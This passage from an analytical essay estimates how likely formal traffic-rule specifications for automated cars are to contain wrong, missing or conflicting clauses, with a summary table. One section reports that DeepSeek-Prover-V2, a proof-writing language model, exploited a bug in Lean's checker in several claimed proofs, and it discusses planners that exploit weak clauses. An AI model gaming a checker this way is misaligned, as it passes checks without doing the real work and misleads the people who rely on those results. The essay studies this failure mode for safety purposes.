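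A definition can be wrong because of a single number. Maierhofer and colleagues calculate the safe distance as

v²/(2a) − w²/(2b) + vt

where v and w are the speeds of the car and the vehicle ahead, a and b are their maximum braking rates, and t is the car's reaction time. With their settings, which include a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, two vehicles at 130 km/h must be 14 metres apart. With a reaction time of one second, the value that Esterle and colleagues chose, the same formula requires 39 metres. Either number may suit a particular car, but the wrong one would affect every clause that uses the predicate.

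A small set of definitions is easier to review. Two independent reviewers who each find 60% of errors would reduce the chance of at least one wrong definition among the 15 predicates from 26% to 4.7%. Testing also helps. Esterle and colleagues found errors in their predicates by applying the rules to recorded traffic.

### Dangerous errors

Many errors make a clause wrong without making the car less safe. If a tenth of all errors are dangerous, the rate of dangerous errors is 0.2% per clause, and the chance of at least one in 200 clauses is 33%. No study supports the figure of a tenth.

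The nearest evidence is on whether errors make a formula too weak or too strong. In the surveys of students and researchers, at least half of the errors were kinds that usually make it too weak. If half of all errors were dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous error would be 86.6%. But a clause can be too weak without being dangerous. German law tells drivers to move back to the right as soon as possible after overtaking. Esterle and colleagues deliberately relaxed this to a ban on moving back before there is a safe gap, so a car that never moves back satisfies their version. That car would annoy other drivers but would seldom cause a crash.

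A clause can also be dangerous because it is too strict. The motorway rule against stopping has exceptions for congestion and for a stationary vehicle ahead, but none for a breakdown. A car that obeyed it literally would keep moving with failing brakes instead of pulling onto the hard shoulder. Finding the share of dangerous errors therefore requires judging the consequences of each error, not just counting the formulas that are too weak.

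If the error rate is 2% per clause and nobody checks the specification, the chance that it contains a dangerous error stays below 5% only if no more than about one error in 78 is dangerous.

### Review

If each reviewer finds 60% of errors, the average in Panko's spreadsheet experiments, one reviewer reduces the error rate per clause from 2% to 0.8% and the chance of at least one error in the specification from 98.2% to 79.9%. A second independent reviewer reduces the rate to 0.32% and the chance to 47.3%. Reducing the chance below 5% takes five such reviewers.

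Adding reviewers helps less when they tend to miss the same errors. If each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching any error in one half of the errors and a 30% chance in the other half, two reviewers leave a quarter of the errors on average, and the specification has a 63.3% chance of containing at least one. If no reviewer can find a fifth of the errors, that chance stays at 55.1% or higher however many people review the specification.

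Checking clauses against recorded traffic mainly finds the ones that are too strict. Esterle and colleagues point out that if nearly every driver breaks a rule, the formula is probably wrong. This check doesn't catch a clause that allows too much. Recordings also can't test clauses about situations they don't contain. In Maierhofer and colleagues' motorway data, no vehicle stopped, turned round or needed to form an emergency lane, so compliance with the rules on those situations was 100%.

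The rate of dangerous errors left after review is the error rate per clause, times the share of errors the reviewers miss, times the share of errors that are dangerous. If two independent reviewers together miss 16% of errors and a tenth of errors are dangerous, the rate is 2% × 0.16 × 0.1, or 0.032% per clause, and the chance of at least one dangerous error in 200 clauses is 6.2%. If the reviewers miss a quarter of the errors and half of all errors are dangerous, the chance is 39.4%. The evidence about formulas fits the second case better, since people tend to overlook weak clauses.

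### Overlapping clauses

So far, one wrong clause has been enough to make the specification wrong. Suppose instead that the 200 clauses cover 100 hazards, two clauses each, and that either clause is enough to prevent its hazard. If errors are independent, the chance that both clauses for a hazard are wrong is 0.02², or 0.04%. The chance that at least one of the 100 hazards has no working clause is then 3.9%.

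This result depends heavily on errors in the two clauses being independent, as it did for missiles with two guidance systems. The same author may misread "until" in both clauses, or both clauses may use the same faulty predicate. If the second clause is wrong 10% of the time when the first is wrong, the chance of an uncovered hazard rises from 3.9% to 18.1%. Errors would be closer to independent if different authors wrote the clauses using different predicates, but Knight and Leveson's programmers shared faults even though they worked separately.

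Overlap also doesn't help when a clause is too strict. All 200 clauses must hold, so if one forbids a necessary manoeuvre, the whole specification forbids it, however many correct clauses allow it. The chance that at least one clause is wrong is still 98.2%.

In the motorway rules, one rule sometimes covers a gap in another, but not always. The rule against stopping defines a standstill as a speed of at most 0.01 metres per second, to allow for measurement error. A car creeping along at 0.02 metres per second, or 72 metres per hour, therefore does not count as stopped. On an open motorway it would break another rule, which forbids a car to travel 15 metres per second or more below its maximum permitted speed unless there is a slow vehicle ahead. But where signs limit the speed to 50 km/h, the maximum is 13.9 metres per second, so the creeping car satisfies both rules.

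### Clauses nobody wrote

The formula counts only errors in the clauses that exist, but a specification can also be missing clauses. Suppose a complete specification needs 200 clauses and its writers have a 1% chance of overlooking each one. If the omissions are independent, there is an 86.6% chance that at least one clause is missing, and proofreading the written clauses doesn't lower it.

The published specifications list many of their omissions. Esterle and colleagues leave out parking, breakdowns, indicators, road signs and driving with limited visibility, and they postpone the formulas for lane choice and right of way. The junction rules leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses, railway vehicles and signals from police officers, and assume a clear view of the junction. These limits are sensible for research papers, and a company could add the missing subjects because they are listed, but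 it could not do the same for any that the authors overlooked.

Some missing clauses matter far more than others. According to official figures for 2019, which Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff cite, mistakes about priority caused 17.6% of car accidents in Germany, following too closely caused 16.1%, and inappropriate speed caused 10.8%. A specification with perfect clauses about speed and distance but none about priority would have no wrong clauses, but it would ignore the most common of these three causes.

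### Conflicts between clauses

Two clauses can each be correct and still be impossible to obey together. Esterle and colleagues found an example in the German regulations. Traffic on the main carriageway of a motorway has right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the next lane must let vehicles merge in turn. The regulations don't list the merging rule as an exception to the rule on right of way, so translating both rules faithfully produces a contradiction.

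A specification with 200 clauses has 19,900 pairs of clauses (200 × 199 / 2). If each pair had an independent one in 10,000 chance of conflict, the chance of at least one conflict would be 86.3%. Keeping it below 5% would require a chance per pair below about one in 390,000. These figures are only illustrations, because most pairs concern situations that never coincide, while rules about the same manoeuvre are far more likely to clash. Conflicts can also involve three or more clauses, and 200 clauses form 1.3 million sets of three.

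Authors avoid many conflicts by writing exceptions. The motorway rule about keeping traffic moving has an exception for a slow vehicle ahead. Without it, a car stuck behind a lorry could have to break either that rule or the safe-distance rule. But each exception is one more thing to get wrong, and it is easy to make one too broad.

Software can help find conflicts between rules, because it can detect them from the formulas alone, without a correct specification to compare them with. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes translating traffic rules into timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks, partly to find rules that conflict. The people responsible must then decide which rule should take priority. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys methods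 that relax lower-priority rules when a car cannot obey them all, and a rulebook works on the same principle. But the order of priority is also part of the specification, so it can be wrong too.

Contradictory assumptions are worse than contradictory requirements, because no car can meet contradictory requirements and the failure is visible, while every car vacuously meets a requirement that depends on contradictory assumptions. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports an example from a set of mathematical problems for automated provers. One assumption was meant to say that a number was the smallest period of a sequence, but under the formal definition a smaller period always existed. Nothing could satisfy the assumption, so any conclusion followed from it by a trivial proof.

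### A system that searches for weak clauses

A weak clause does harm only when the car does something the clause wrongly allows. No human driver would creep along a motorway at 72 metres per hour to get around a rule against stopping, but a planning program might if it scores better by waiting in place and must satisfy the two motorway rules.

If the elements are plans, the formula shows how much searching matters. Suppose that one plan in a million satisfies the specification but is dangerous. A system that accepts the first plan that satisfies the specification will choose a dangerous one once in a million times. Now suppose that dangerous plans are faster than safe ones, and that the system compares a million random plans and takes the fastest. It will choose a dangerous plan 63% of the time. With ten million plans, that rises to more than 99.99%. A verifier won't reject the dangerous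 plan, because the plan satisfies the specification as written.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a real bug in Lean, a programming language for writing and checking mathematical proofs. In older versions, a command that searches Lean's library for a useful theorem could report success even though Lean's core checker had never verified the result. Triggering the bug required an unusual combination of an automatically inserted placeholder for a missing proof and a mismatch between types, which an ordinary user would have little reason to produce. But DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, relied on the bug in at least three of its claimed solutions.

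Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, will find and exploit any loophole that increases their reward. Three proofs are weak evidence for a claim about every loophole, and the loophole here was in the checking software, not a specification. The proofs do show that a system trained to pass a check can reach a rare fault in that check. Lean's developers fixed the bug in a later version.

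Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the same problem under the name Goodhart's law, often summarised as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They write that a specification may need to be highly accurate to remain reliable, especially for a system that is good at optimising or planning. For such a system, the chance of at least one dangerous gap matters more than the average number of gaps, since one may be enough to cause harm.

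### What a faulty specification still prevents

At an error rate of 2% per clause, a specification with 200 clauses has four wrong clauses on average and a 98% chance of at least one. If each correct clause prevents one equally serious hazard and a wrong clause prevents nothing, the specification still prevents 98% of the harm on average, so it can be very useful even though it almost certainly contains an error.

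That reply works best for a system that does not search for gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues offer three ways to limit the damage from a system that does. One is to write conservative clauses, which rule out more than necessary so that errors are more likely to make the car useless than dangerous. Another is to add clauses that make a system safer without guaranteeing safety. The third is to write specifications that a system can fully satisfy, to "relieve optimisation pressure". For example, a car can fully satisfy a speed limit, but it can always try to reduce its travel time further.

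This helps only partly if the car has other goals. A taxi company will want its cars to be fast as well as lawful, and the goal of speed creates pressure to find gaps in the specification. The rulebooks that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for vehicles may themselves include objectives to maximise.

A short core specification may be the better protection. Ten clauses, each with a 2% chance of error, have an 18.3% chance of containing at least one error, and two independent reviewers would reduce that to 3.2%. If those ten clauses prevent the worst outcomes, such as collisions, and the car must satisfy them at all times, an error elsewhere in the list matters less. This extends Dalrymple and colleagues' backup system, whose core specification applies outside the scenarios that the main one covers. But a clause such as "never collide" is short because it leaves the hard part to the world model,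 which must predict what every other road user will do.

### All the variants

Unless otherwise noted, the table assumes 200 clauses with an error rate of 2% per clause and shows the chance that at least one clause is wrong.

| Variant | Chance | Measured inputs | Assumed inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain formula, 1% error rate | 86.6% | 1.0% of problems in *AuXSpec* | Same rate for clauses; independence |
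| Plain formula, 2% | 98.2% | None | Error rate; independence |
| Plain formula, 5% | >99.99% | None | Error rate; independence |
| One wrong clause in 3,900 | 5% | None | Error rate; independence |
| Clustering, k = 1 | 80% | None for clauses; spreadsheet audits gave k of about 0.3 to 1.1 | k; error rate |
| Errors only in 15 shared predicates | 26% | None | Number of predicates; no other errors |
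| Errors only in 100 shared predicates | 87% | None | Number of predicates; no other errors |
| Dangerous error, if a tenth of errors are dangerous | 33% | None | Dangerous share; error rate |
| Dangerous error, if half are | 87% | Share of errors in student and researcher formulas that usually weaken them | That all such errors are dangerous; error rate |
| Two independent reviewers | 47% | 60% detection, for spreadsheets | Same detection for clauses; independence |
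| Two reviewers, half of the errors hard to find | 63% | 60% average detection, for spreadsheets | Split between easy and hard errors |
| Dangerous error after two independent reviews, a tenth dangerous | 6% | 60% detection, for spreadsheets | Dangerous share; independence |
| Dangerous error after two reviews, half hard to find, half dangerous | 39% | 60% average detection, for spreadsheets | Dangerous share; split between easy and hard errors |
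| Uncovered hazard, two independent clauses each | 4% | None | Complete overlap; independence |
| Uncovered hazard, second clause wrong 10% of the time when the first is | 18% | None | Complete overlap; the 10% |
| Missing clause, 1% overlooked | 87% | None | Rate of omission; independence |
| Conflict, one pair in 10,000 | 86% | None | Rate of conflict; independence |
| Core of ten clauses, two independent reviewers | 3% | 60% detection, for spreadsheets | Error rate; independence |
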